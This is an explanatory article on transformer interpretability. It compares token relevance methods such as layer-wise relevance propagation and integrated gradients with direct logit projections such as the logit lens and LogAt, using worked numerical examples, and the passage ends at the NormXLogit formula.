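# Token attribution scores and direct logit projections in transformers: how they compare and what agreement shows

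## What are the two kinds of score, and why compare them?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many text classifiers. It takes in a text and returns a number for each possible answer, such as each sentiment label or each word that might come next. To explain a particular prediction, researchers often use one of two kinds of score. *Token relevance* divides the credit for the output among the words of the input. A *direct projection* takes a vector from inside the network and measures how strongly it already supports a given answer. Both can be shown as heat maps over the same sentence, but how useful one is as a check on the other depends on what each score measures.

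### From a sentence to a verdict

BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018), can be used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Given the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb," it first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front. It then turns each token into a vector of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) that encodes the token's identity and position. The model keeps one vector per position and revises it in each layer, of which the smaller BERT has twelve. The vector at one position after a given layer is a *hidden state*.

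Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over the positions it can draw on, then uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. So the hidden state at "acting" can pick up information from "superb", and after a few layers no hidden state reflects only the token it started from. In BERT every position can draw on every other, but in a GPT-style language model, which predicts the next token, a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

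Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, so that every position has a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the *residual stream*: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Direct projections depend on this structure, since a sum comes apart into its terms. (BERT rescales the sum itself after each addition, whereas most later models rescale only the input to each block, and the bookkeeping is cleaner for those.)

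The last layer produces one final hidden state per token, and the classifier uses only the one at its *read position*, which here is [CLS]. GPT-style classifiers typically read from the last token instead, because no earlier position can draw on the whole text. The *output head* computes a *logit* for each class by taking the dot product of that hidden state with the class's weight vector. Suppose the review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Adding 10 to both logits would not change these probabilities. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and researchers often explain the *logit difference* between two answers, which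 is 3 here.

The final hidden state at "superb" has no effect on the verdict. Replacing it with zeros after the last layer would leave both logits unchanged. The vector at [CLS] starts out the same for every review, so anything in it that distinguishes this review from another must have arrived through attention. "Superb" therefore affects the verdict only through what attention carried from its position to [CLS], either directly or through other positions.

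### Two questions about one prediction

Token relevance measures how much each input token accounts for the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes it as a single score for each input position. Some methods also give the score a sign, positive for a token that raised the prediction and negative for one that lowered it. The two methods that matter most here are layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit backwards through the network and splits it up at every layer. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a neutral input, the *baseline*, to the real one.

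A direct projection score measures how far a vector inside the model points towards "positive". The vector might be a whole hidden state or just what a single attention head added to it, and the score is its dot product with the output weights for that class. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues treat the two kinds of score separately, as input attribution and component attribution. This separation is useful because a word can matter a great deal even if no vector near it points towards the answer. In the example, "but" might affect the output by shifting attention from the first clause to the second, even if nothing the model computes at its position resembles "positive". Or a vector in the third layer might not align with the output weights for any class, yet still feed a later MLP that produces most of the prediction. Direct projections of those vectors would miss both effects. Token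 relevance is meant to include them, though how well it does so depends on the method.

The two kinds of score do share a property, *additivity*: the scores sum to the output, or to its change from a baseline. Write *f(x)* for the logit on the actual input, *f(x′)* for the logit on the baseline, and *R₁* to *Rₙ* for the token scores. Then either

*R₁ + … + Rₙ = f(x)*

or

*R₁ + … + Rₙ = f(x) − f(x′)*.

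In relevance propagation, the first version is called conservation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the second completeness and prove that integrated gradients satisfies it. Conservation is only approximate, because the network's constant bias terms absorb some of the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that the token scores add up to the logit only if all the biases are set to zero, so checking the sum with zero biases is a useful test of the code.

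Because the output head is linear, the direct projections of all the terms in the residual stream at the read position sum to the logit, apart from biases and rescaling. Each projection scores the output of one part of the model, whereas relevance scores are assigned to tokens.

Additivity is useful, but it doesn't determine how credit is divided among the words. Scores of −1.5 for "drags", +3 for "superb" and +0.5 for everything else combined sum to the logit of 2. So does a list that gives 2 to "the" and 0 to every other word. Even well-motivated methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik value, a method from the economics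 of cost-sharing, gives each number half. Both lists sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either seems somewhat subjective.

### Faithful, or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that many researchers had conflated. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. A heat map that highlights "superb" is plausible, but that is little evidence that it is faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

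In their second example, also fictional, an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So an explanation can be measurably useful even when it is false.

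Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject gold labels, the right answers that annotators supply. An annotator can mark "superb" as the word that should decide how a review is classified, but the model may not have relied on it, and people want explanations of wrong predictions at least as much as of correct ones.

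*Learning to Explain* (2026) disputes this. It presents a method that learns its explanations from human rationales, and argues that agreement with people is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses because the usual tests of faithfulness have many problems. Those problems are real, but the judge in the example above is a high-stakes user, and a method that has learned to highlight what people expect would show the judge what people expect, regardless of what the model had done.

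Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and they expect that someone can always find an input on which it fails. Six years later, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still finds that most definitions of faithfulness are informal or amount to one particular test. Its own definition ties faithfulness to a stated family of interventions, such as masking tokens. The scores must predict how those interventions change the output, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in the same way. A score can therefore be faithful with respect to masking and unfaithful with respect to another change, which seems right.

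The scores can't be checked against an answer key, because nobody has a list of how much each token truly mattered to a trained model. All the network's weights are open to inspection, but none of them records how much the word "superb" counted in a review. Deleting the word and measuring the change in the logit doesn't reveal this either, since a review with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test of attributions they could think of had this problem: it could not separate the effects of an artificial input from a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method.

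Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method builds in choices about what to compare the input with and how to split the credit. The example of the smaller of two numbers supports this. Some scores are still wrong on almost any view. If two inputs differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature should not get a score of zero, but plain gradients can give it one. Even with such errors ruled out, there is much room for reasonable disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

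Researchers have no ground truth to check scores against, so they compare methods with each other. Direct projections look attractive for this because they use the model's own output weights and need only one run of the model, with no backward pass. They also require no baseline, which helps because, as Arras and colleagues observe, a user without ground truth has no criterion for tuning such a choice. But agreement is informative only if the two methods could have disagreed. Methods that make the same simplification may agree even when the simplification is a bad one. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong, since they may measure different things.

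### Three numbers with one name

To check a relevance score of +3 for "superb" against a direct logit projection, we need a projection for that token. At least three numbers in the literature could be taken as the token's logit contribution.

The *position logit* is the easiest to compute. It is the score for "positive" when the output head is applied to the final hidden state at the token's own position. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) use it in *NormXLogit* as an attribution method called LogAt. They reason that the vector at [CLS] comes to resemble the tokens it draws on most, and that final hidden states still retain much of the identity of their own tokens. They may be right, and the position logit may well pick out sentiment words, but it is not part of the actual logit because the classifier never uses that hidden state. The position logit for "superb" is the score the head would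 have returned if it had read from that position instead of [CLS]. The position logits of a sentence need not sum to any particular value.

A *source-token contribution* is the part of the actual logit that attention in a given layer carries directly from the position of "superb" to the read position. Researchers can add up these contributions over layers and over whole stretches of text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes using them to compare how much an operator's instructions and a user's message each contribute to a model's next token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) lists splitting the logit by source token as a separate tool from the "logit lens", which applies the output head to intermediate hidden states.

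However, a position's contribution does not come only from the token at that position. By the time a late layer uses the hidden state at "superb", that state also contains information from "acting" and "but". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports strong mixing from the third layer onwards. A position's own token generally remained the largest single contributor to its hidden state, although the other tokens combined could contribute more. The *traced-back share* corrects for this mixing by tracing each amount back to the input tokens. *DePass* (2025) does this by splitting every hidden state into one component per input token, carrying the components forward through the network, and projecting them at the end.

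*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a language model continues "Once upon a" with "time". Attention adds 10 to the logit for "time" from the second position ("upon") and 4 from the third ("a"). "Upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third. The source-token contribution of "upon" is 10, while its traced-back share is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The position logit would be a different number, and neither of the other two determines it. Applying the output head at "upon" gives the model's score for "time" as the next word after "upon", where the text has "a".

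The traced-back share is closest in meaning to token relevance, since both are about input tokens, but it is also the furthest from a simple reading of the model's output weights. To get from 10 to 6, Ferrando and colleagues had to assume that each hidden state is a weighted average of the hidden states one layer below, and estimate the weights. This tracing is itself an attribution method, and its assumptions may fail in the same places as those of the method it is supposed to check.

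## How do relevance propagation and integrated gradients score a token?

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input number measures how fast the logit changes when that number changes slightly. *Gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the number itself. It is about the simplest way to score a network's inputs, since any deep learning library can compute all the gradients in one backward pass. For a linear function such as *f = 3x₁ − x₂*, it returns exactly the terms of the sum, *3x₁* and *−x₂*. Transformers aren't linear, so their gradient × input scores can be badly wrong. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over many inputs, while relevance propagation uses only the actual input and modifies the gradient.

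### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues show the fault with a very small network, *f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives *x* a score of zero, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output.

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance covered:

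*IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

Here *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Completeness always holds because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the slope along a path gives the total change in the output.

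The scores would add up along any other path too, but the division among the inputs could differ. In the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, the straight line gives all the credit to the first. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) that raises the first number to 1 before raising the second would give all the credit to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs get equal scores if they have equal values and equal baselines and swapping them never changes the function. That is a good reason to prefer the straight line, but it doesn't prove the choice right for a user who doesn't care about symmetry.

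### What a user has to choose for text

A word can't be partly present, so for text the path runs through the embedding vectors, and most points along it don't correspond to any word. The user chooses the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector for text. They also advise checking that the model's score there is near zero, because otherwise the token scores don't add up to the output itself. For example, if a classifier returns a logit of 1.5 for "positive" on zero vectors and 2 on the film review, the token scores sum to 0.5, and "superb" may score low only because the model already rates the baseline as positive.

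Other possible baselines are the embedding of a padding or mask token, repeated at every position, or an average over several random inputs. With random baselines, the scores sum to the output minus the mean output on the baselines (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). Because of the factor *(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)*, anything identical in the baseline and the input scores exactly zero. If the baseline keeps [CLS] in place, for example, [CLS] scores zero regardless of what the model does with it. Arras and colleagues warn that in computer vision the baseline greatly affected the quality of explanations, and that zero could be a poor choice there.

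The user also has to approximate the integral, in practice by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. For the small ReLU network, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives a score of 0.67 with 3 steps, 0.9 with 20 and about 0.99 with 300. The exact score is 1. By completeness, the scores should sum to *f(x) − f(x′)*, so the user can compare the two and take more steps if there is a gap. Passing this check does not show whether the baseline was sensible.

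Relevance propagation and integrated gradients give one score per embedding dimension, so each token has hundreds of scores. Adding them up gives a token score that keeps its sign and preserves completeness. Some users instead take the length of the vector or add only the positive entries. Two people can therefore report different scores for the same token even when they agree about the model. If a token had just two dimensions, with scores of +5 and −4, its token score would be 1 by plain addition, 6.4 by length and 5 by positive entries.

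### Relevance propagation through linear layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no path and no chosen baseline. Starting from the logit, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it. A linear layer computes *zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ*, where the *w*'s are weights and *bⱼ* is a constant bias. The *epsilon rule* divides the relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

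*Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ*

Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a neuron and the bias adds 2, giving the neuron a value of 4. If the neuron receives a relevance of 2, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5. The remaining 1 is assigned to the bias and isn't propagated further back.

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero and also absorbs a little relevance. It matters when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of +100 and −99.99 and no bias, the neuron's value is 0.01, and the rule without *ε* would multiply the incoming relevance by 10,000 for one input and by −9,999 for the other.

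In a transformer, biases absorb relevance in the linear layers, the learned offset in layer normalisation and the output head. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the original version of LRP counted each bias as an extra neuron with a fixed value of 1. Under this approach, the relevance that biases absorb is kept but not assigned to any token. A user can also share that relevance equally among the inputs or leave the biases out.

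The share of relevance that goes to the bias shows that LRP has an implicit baseline. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), integrated gradients scores stay the same if someone converts an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model and the baseline to match. The epsilon rule lacks this property. Suppose a model returns the number of Fahrenheit degrees above freezing, *F* − 32. At 50°F the output is 18, and the epsilon rule gives 50 to the temperature and −32 to the bias. Written for Celsius, the model is 1.8 × *C*, and at 10°C the epsilon rule gives 18 to the temperature. Integrated gradients gives it 18 both times if the baseline is the freezing point. The epsilon rule's score changes because the rule measures every contribution from zero, which is a different temperature on each scale.

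### Activations and normalisation

An MLP applies an activation function to each number separately between its two linear layers. Each output depends on only one input, so the *identity rule* passes the relevance back unchanged. Arras and colleagues report that early transformer implementations, including the one from 2022 described below, did not carry relevance through the activation in this way. Two heat maps labelled LRP may therefore come from different calculations.

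Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what gradient × input does to relevance here. With *v* for the variance and *ε* now for the small constant inside the normalisation, the share that gets through is

*1 − v/(v + ε)*

For *v* = 1 and *ε* = 10⁻⁶ this is about one millionth, because doubling every entry of the vector also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the output the same. The gradient therefore shows no effect from scaling the vector, and the scores of its entries cancel.

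Ali and colleagues hold the standard deviation constant while computing the explanation. The rest of the normalisation is then linear, so the epsilon rule applies. Achtibat and colleagues later derived much the same treatment from a Taylor expansion around zero, which gives it some justification beyond avoiding the collapse.

The same insensitivity to scale can make integrated gradients inaccurate. BERT normalises the sum of its input embeddings before the first layer. If a user takes that sum as the input and zero as the baseline, the model returns practically the same logits 1% of the way along the path as at the end. Nearly all the change happens so close to the baseline that even 300 evenly spaced steps miss it. The completeness check would reveal the problem. Starting the path after the normalisation avoids it, as does varying only the token embeddings and keeping the position embeddings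 fixed.

### Two treatments of attention

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives an *attention score*, and softmax turns these scores into weights for summing the value vectors. A token can therefore affect the result through its value, which the head copies, or through its key or query, which help determine where the head copies from.

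Gradient × input overcounts because it counts both routes in full. For a product *ab*, it assigns *ab* to each factor, so the total is twice the actual output. Ali and colleagues prove that the relevance of an attention head's inputs can differ from that of its output by a term that depends on how the attention scores vary with the token vectors. They expect this term to be non-zero because the scores are computed from those vectors.

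Their remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP, freezes attention by treating its weights as constants, so all the relevance flows to the values and none to the queries and keys. Suppose a head at [CLS] puts a weight of 0.75 on "superb" and 0.25 on "drags", and their values point towards "positive" with strengths of 4 and −4. The head contributes 3 − 1 = 2. If that is also the relevance that arrives, CP-LRP gives +3 to "superb" and −1 to "drags". The total is right, but CP-LRP gives the word "but" no relevance for its effect on the attention weights, even if that word is why the head attended mainly to "superb".

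AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Here the two values get 1.5 and −0.5, and the two weights also get 1.5 and −0.5. The relevance of the weights then passes back through softmax to the attention scores:

*Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)*

where *xᵢ* is an attention score, *sᵢ* its weight and *Rᵢ′* the relevance of that weight. Attention scores of 1.10 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The score for "superb" then gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75) ≈ 0.82, and the score for "drags" gets 0. Each attention score is itself a product, so its relevance is halved between query and key. In total "superb" gets about 1.91, "drags" −0.5 and [CLS], whose query helped to set the weights, 0.41.

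These sum to 1.82, and softmax has absorbed the missing 0.18. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by arguing that softmax has a hidden bias, since it returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. They show that the equal split is also the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero, a natural choice because the product is zero if either factor is.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions whether relevance should pass through softmax at all. When a head's attention scores are all alike, it spreads its attention evenly by default, and the weights carry no evidence about the input. If the scores are large but similar, removing a token can have a large effect that the gradient at the actual input doesn't reveal. The paper reports that CP-LRP agrees better than AttnLRP with the effect of deleting tokens, although the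 best method in the benchmark by Arras and colleagues varies by model.

I doubt either treatment is always better, because freezing attention leaves out a real effect and AttnLRP estimates that effect with a linear approximation that may be poor.

### Both as a modified gradient × input

Neither version of LRP needs special code for every layer. We can define the relevance of each neuron as its value times the gradient of the output with respect to it, so that *Rⱼ = zⱼ × ∂f/∂zⱼ*. By the chain rule, the gradient at an input of a linear layer is *Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂zⱼ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼRⱼ/zⱼ*. Multiplying by *zᵢ* gives the epsilon rule with *ε* = 0, so linear layers need no change. Arras and colleagues note that computing LRP this way doesn't divide by *zⱼ*, so the stabiliser is unnecessary.

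For the other operations, the programmer rewrites the formula so that its value stays the same but the library treats part of it as a constant. In PyTorch, the *detach* function marks that part. Ali and colleagues used it to freeze attention and normalisation, and Arras and colleagues extended the approach to AttnLRP and gave proofs for all the rules.

| Operation | Held constant | Resulting rule |
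|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Nothing | Epsilon rule with *ε* = 0 |
| Activation *g(z)*, written as *z × g(z)/z* | The ratio *g(z)/z* | Relevance passes unchanged |
| Normalisation | The divisor | Same as a linear layer |
| Attention weight × value in CP-LRP | The weight | All relevance goes to the value |
| Product *ab* in AttnLRP, written as *½ab + ½ab* | One of the halves | Each factor gets half |
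| Softmax in AttnLRP | Nothing | The softmax rule above |

In the product row, half of the product is held constant, so the gradient with respect to *a* is *½b*, and multiplying by *a* gives *½ab*. This version of AttnLRP ran nearly twice as fast on BERT, and about 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model, as an earlier toolbox that computed relevance explicitly at each layer.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses such a modified gradient to explain a forecasting model, but then averages absolute values over many samples, so the scores lose their signs and are no longer additive. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, another way to make the code general-purpose. DynamicLRP works backwards through the graph of operations that the library records during the forward pass and applies a propagation rule at each node.

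### Regrouping a product changes its relevance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they return the same output for every input. *Implementation invariance* requires an attribution method to give them the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that without this property, the scores may reflect a network's architecture instead of the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues add the practical concern that several settings of a network's weights often compute the same function, and training may end at any of them depending on where it started.

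They had already used two arrangements of ReLU units to show that LRP violates this requirement. You et al. found that AttnLRP's equal split also violates it, which simple arithmetic can show. Let *y = x₁x₂x₃* with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that *y* = 24.

If the network computes *(x₁x₂)x₃*, the first split gives 12 to the pair *x₁x₂* and 12 to *x₃*. The pair's 12 then splits equally, so the relevances are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes *x₁(x₂x₃)*, then *x₁* gets 12 and the other two get 6 each, so the relevances are (12, 6, 6). Both lists sum to 24, so a conservation check finds no error in either. But *x₁* looks half as important as *x₃* with the first bracketing and twice as important with the second, although the product is the same.

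Integrated gradients gives both versions the same scores. It uses only the gradient of the final output with respect to the inputs, and by the chain rule that gradient is the same whichever intermediate steps the network takes. LRP changes the derivatives at the intermediate steps, so its scores can differ between versions. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 8 under either grouping. Changing the baseline to (1, 1, 1) changes the scores to 5.5, 8 and 9.5, which sum to 23 instead of 24 because the output at that baseline is 1.

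An ordinary transformer applies softmax to the product of queries and keys before multiplying by the values, so the three can't simply be regrouped. Some models use *linear attention*, which omits softmax and so allows either grouping. You et al. built small linear-attention networks to classify handwritten digits and found that AttnLRP's scores differed between the two groupings. They suggest that standard attention may have a similar problem, which seems plausible but doesn't follow from the example.

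I think an explanation of how a network reached its answer should generally depend on its internal steps, because two programs can return the same answers by different methods, and someone who wants to know the method needs a score that reflects it. But hardly anyone wants an explanation to report the order in which a program multiplies three numbers, and under the equal split that order can change a number's score by a factor of two.

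### The relevance of position

Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so transformers need a *positional encoding*. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, and the original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines. Llama models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on position. ALiBi adjusts the attention scores according to the distance between tokens.

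Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP rules lose the relevance that belongs to positional encodings. When the model adds a position vector to a token embedding, the epsilon rule divides the relevance between them. If the explanation reports only the token embedding's share, its scores no longer sum to the logit. In three sizes of DeiT, a transformer that classifies images, the positional share was between 9% and 22% of the total.

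Whether the scores include positional relevance depends on where the calculation stops. Ali and colleagues checked conservation using embeddings with position already added as the input, so their scores included it. The claim that all earlier methods lose positional relevance is therefore too strong for encodings added to the embeddings, although a combined score can't separate the relevance of a word from that of its position in the sentence.

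The repair treats each input as a token paired with its position, and gives the position a separate score at every layer that uses the encoding. For added position vectors, the epsilon rule supplies this score. For rotary encodings, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a factor in a product and apply AttnLRP's equal split, so the rotation gets half the relevance of the rotated query and key. Earlier rules treated the rotation as a constant and passed all of that relevance to the tokens. In rotary models, then, the new rule mostly moves relevance from tokens to positions rather than recovering lost relevance.

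To show that the earlier rules are unfaithful, the paper constructs an attention layer with ALiBi whose query, key and value weights are all zero, so that the output comes from distances and a constant bias. Existing LRP rules give both input tokens a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues count as a failure. But zero seems the right score for how much each word mattered, because changing either token would have no effect on the output. The rules leave out a score for position, which is a problem only if position counts as part of the input.

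The paper's experiments give the repair modest support. On Llama 2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews, it raised one perturbation score, where higher is better, from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. For next-word prediction with Llama 3, the score rose from 0.559 to 0.562. Positional relevance alone reached 0.771 on the film reviews, which the paper takes as a sign of how much earlier methods had overlooked. But positional relevance could also do well because it still contains information about which words the model attended to. With rotary encodings, a position's score is half the relevance of the query and key at that position, and the query and key depend on the words as well as their positions.

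This method computes a token's final score by adding up only the positive entries across dimensions and layers. The score can never be negative, so it can't show that "drags" is evidence against a positive verdict. The token scores also need not sum to the logit, even where the underlying rules conserve relevance.

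## How does projecting hidden states onto the output layer give a score?

The final hidden state is a sum, so a direct projection splits the logit into one number per term. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients instead work backward from the logit to the input words.

Take a GPT-style classifier with two layers and the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb." The read position is the last token, the full stop. Its final hidden state is

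*h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂*

where *e* is the embedding of the full stop, and *a* and *m* are the vectors that the attention block and the MLP added in each layer. If *w* is the weight vector for "positive", the logit is

*w·h = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + w·a₂ + w·m₂*

Ferrando and colleagues write the logit of a language model in the same way, with *w* as the column of the unembedding matrix for a particular word. Suppose the logit is 2 and the terms are these:

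| Term at the read position | Direct projection | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

*Direct logit attribution* reports the projections of the separate terms. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output head to the whole hidden state after each layer, and so gives a running total: 0.8 after layer 1 and 2.0 after layer 2. (The embedding contributes 0.1 to any review that has a full stop in the same place, so whatever is particular to this review must be in the other four terms.)

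To explain a logit difference, a user changes only *w*, replacing it with the difference between the weight vectors of the two answers.

### The scale of the final hidden state

The equation leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the final hidden state before the head uses it. This step divides the hidden state by a scale that depends on all the terms, so the score no longer splits into independent contributions from each term.

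The usual remedy is to record the scale from the actual run and treat it as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do for relevance propagation. The normalisation is then linear and can be absorbed into *w*. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, counts this as one of the approximations in direct logit attribution. BERT rescales the sum after every block, so each term must also pass through all the later scales.

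The choice of scale can change whether a layer appears to raise or lower a logit. Suppose that before any division, the running total in the example is 3.2 after layer 1 and 8 after layer 2, and that the final scale is 4. Direct logit attribution divides both totals by 4, which gives the 0.8 and 2.0 in the table, so layer 2 appears to raise the logit by 1.2. The logit lens normally divides each hidden state by its own scale. If the smaller state after layer 1 has a scale of 1, the lens gives 3.2 after layer 1 and 2.0 after layer 2, so layer 2 appears to lower the logit by 1.2.

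Both calculations are correct. Layer 2 added a vector that points towards "positive", but it added even more in other directions, so the normalisation shrank the result. The example exaggerates the effect, but hidden states do tend to grow from layer to layer. Subtracting one logit-lens reading from the next therefore gives the layer's direct contribution only if both readings use the same scale. The lens is safer for ranking answers at a single layer because, ignoring biases, the normalisation divides every logit by the same positive number, which can't change their order.

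### Splitting attention by source token

The table has rows for blocks, and a heat map needs scores for words. The attention rows can supply some. An attention head adds up value vectors from the positions it attends to, so its output is also a sum:

*w·a = Σⱼ Aⱼ (w·uⱼ) + w·b*

Here *Aⱼ* is the head's attention weight on position *j*, *uⱼ* is that position's value vector transformed by the head's output matrix, and *b* is the block's output bias. With several heads, each position's contributions add up across heads.

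Suppose layer 2 has one head and no output bias. The head gives "superb" an attention weight of 0.5, and that token's transformed value projects to 3. "Drags" gets a weight of 0.2 and its value projects to −4, while "but" gets 0.1 and its value projects to 1. The other positions share the remaining 0.2, and their values project to 0.5 on average. Multiplying the weights by the projected values gives source-token contributions of 1.5 for "superb", −0.8 for "drags", 0.1 for "but" and 0.1 for the rest, which add up to the 0.9 in the table.

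Like CP-LRP, this split takes the attention weights as given, so the 0.1 for "but" leaves out any effect the word had on them. A smaller distortion comes from the constant bias that value vectors usually contain, which is the same at every position. The split by Ferrando and colleagues divides this bias among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, so a token can receive credit for a number that doesn't depend on it.

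Adding up the heads' contributions can also hide a conflict between them, because the total shows only their net effect. In one example from the paper, GPT-2 Small is given a prompt in which Yvette and Angie were working at the mountain and Yvette decided to give a banana to someone. The model should continue with "Angie". Some of its late heads use the earlier "Angie" to raise the logit of that name relative to "Yvette", while others use the same word to lower it.

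An MLP's output can't be split by source token in this way, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to the whole vector at the read position. It can be split by neuron, since each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Ferrando and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that consistently raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it raised "movie" relative to "movies". Such results are informative about the model, but they don't show how much each input token contributed. In the two-layer example, the MLPs contributed 0.6 of the logit of 2, and none of that 0.6 is included in any word's source-token contribution.

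### Applying the head at every position

LogAt, from Abbasi and colleagues, scores every token with much less work. Each token's score is the logit at its position for the class the model predicted, so one forward pass is enough and the same code works for any model with an output head. Scores can be positive or negative, and using another class's logit gives the scores for that class.

The claim that final hidden states retain their own tokens' identity depends on the residual connections. Abbasi and colleagues cite a finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that a position's own vector contributes more to an attention block's output than the information mixed in from other positions, mainly because the residual connection adds the original vector back unchanged. They infer that the logit at "superb" directly reflects the word's contribution.

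This conclusion wouldn't follow even if every hidden state preserved its token perfectly, because the classifier uses only the hidden state at the read position. The hidden state at "superb" could fully preserve the word while no attention head at the read position attended to it. Fine-tuning also doesn't train the output head on the other final states, so its outputs for them are a by-product.

A further problem with GPT-style classifiers is that the hidden state at "drags" can't contain information from later words, so the word's position logit would be the same whether the review continued "but the acting is superb" or "and the acting is worse".

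LogAt may still work as a proxy. The layers use the same weights at every position, so a model that builds a vector pointing towards "positive" at "superb" may also copy something similar to the read position. This will vary with the model and the task, and deletion tests can measure how good the proxy is. A good result would show that LogAt predicts which tokens matter, but not that its scores are a breakdown of the logit.

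NormXLogit multiplies the LogAt score by the length of the token's input embedding:

*NormXLogit(i) = ‖xᵢ‖ × LogAt(i)*

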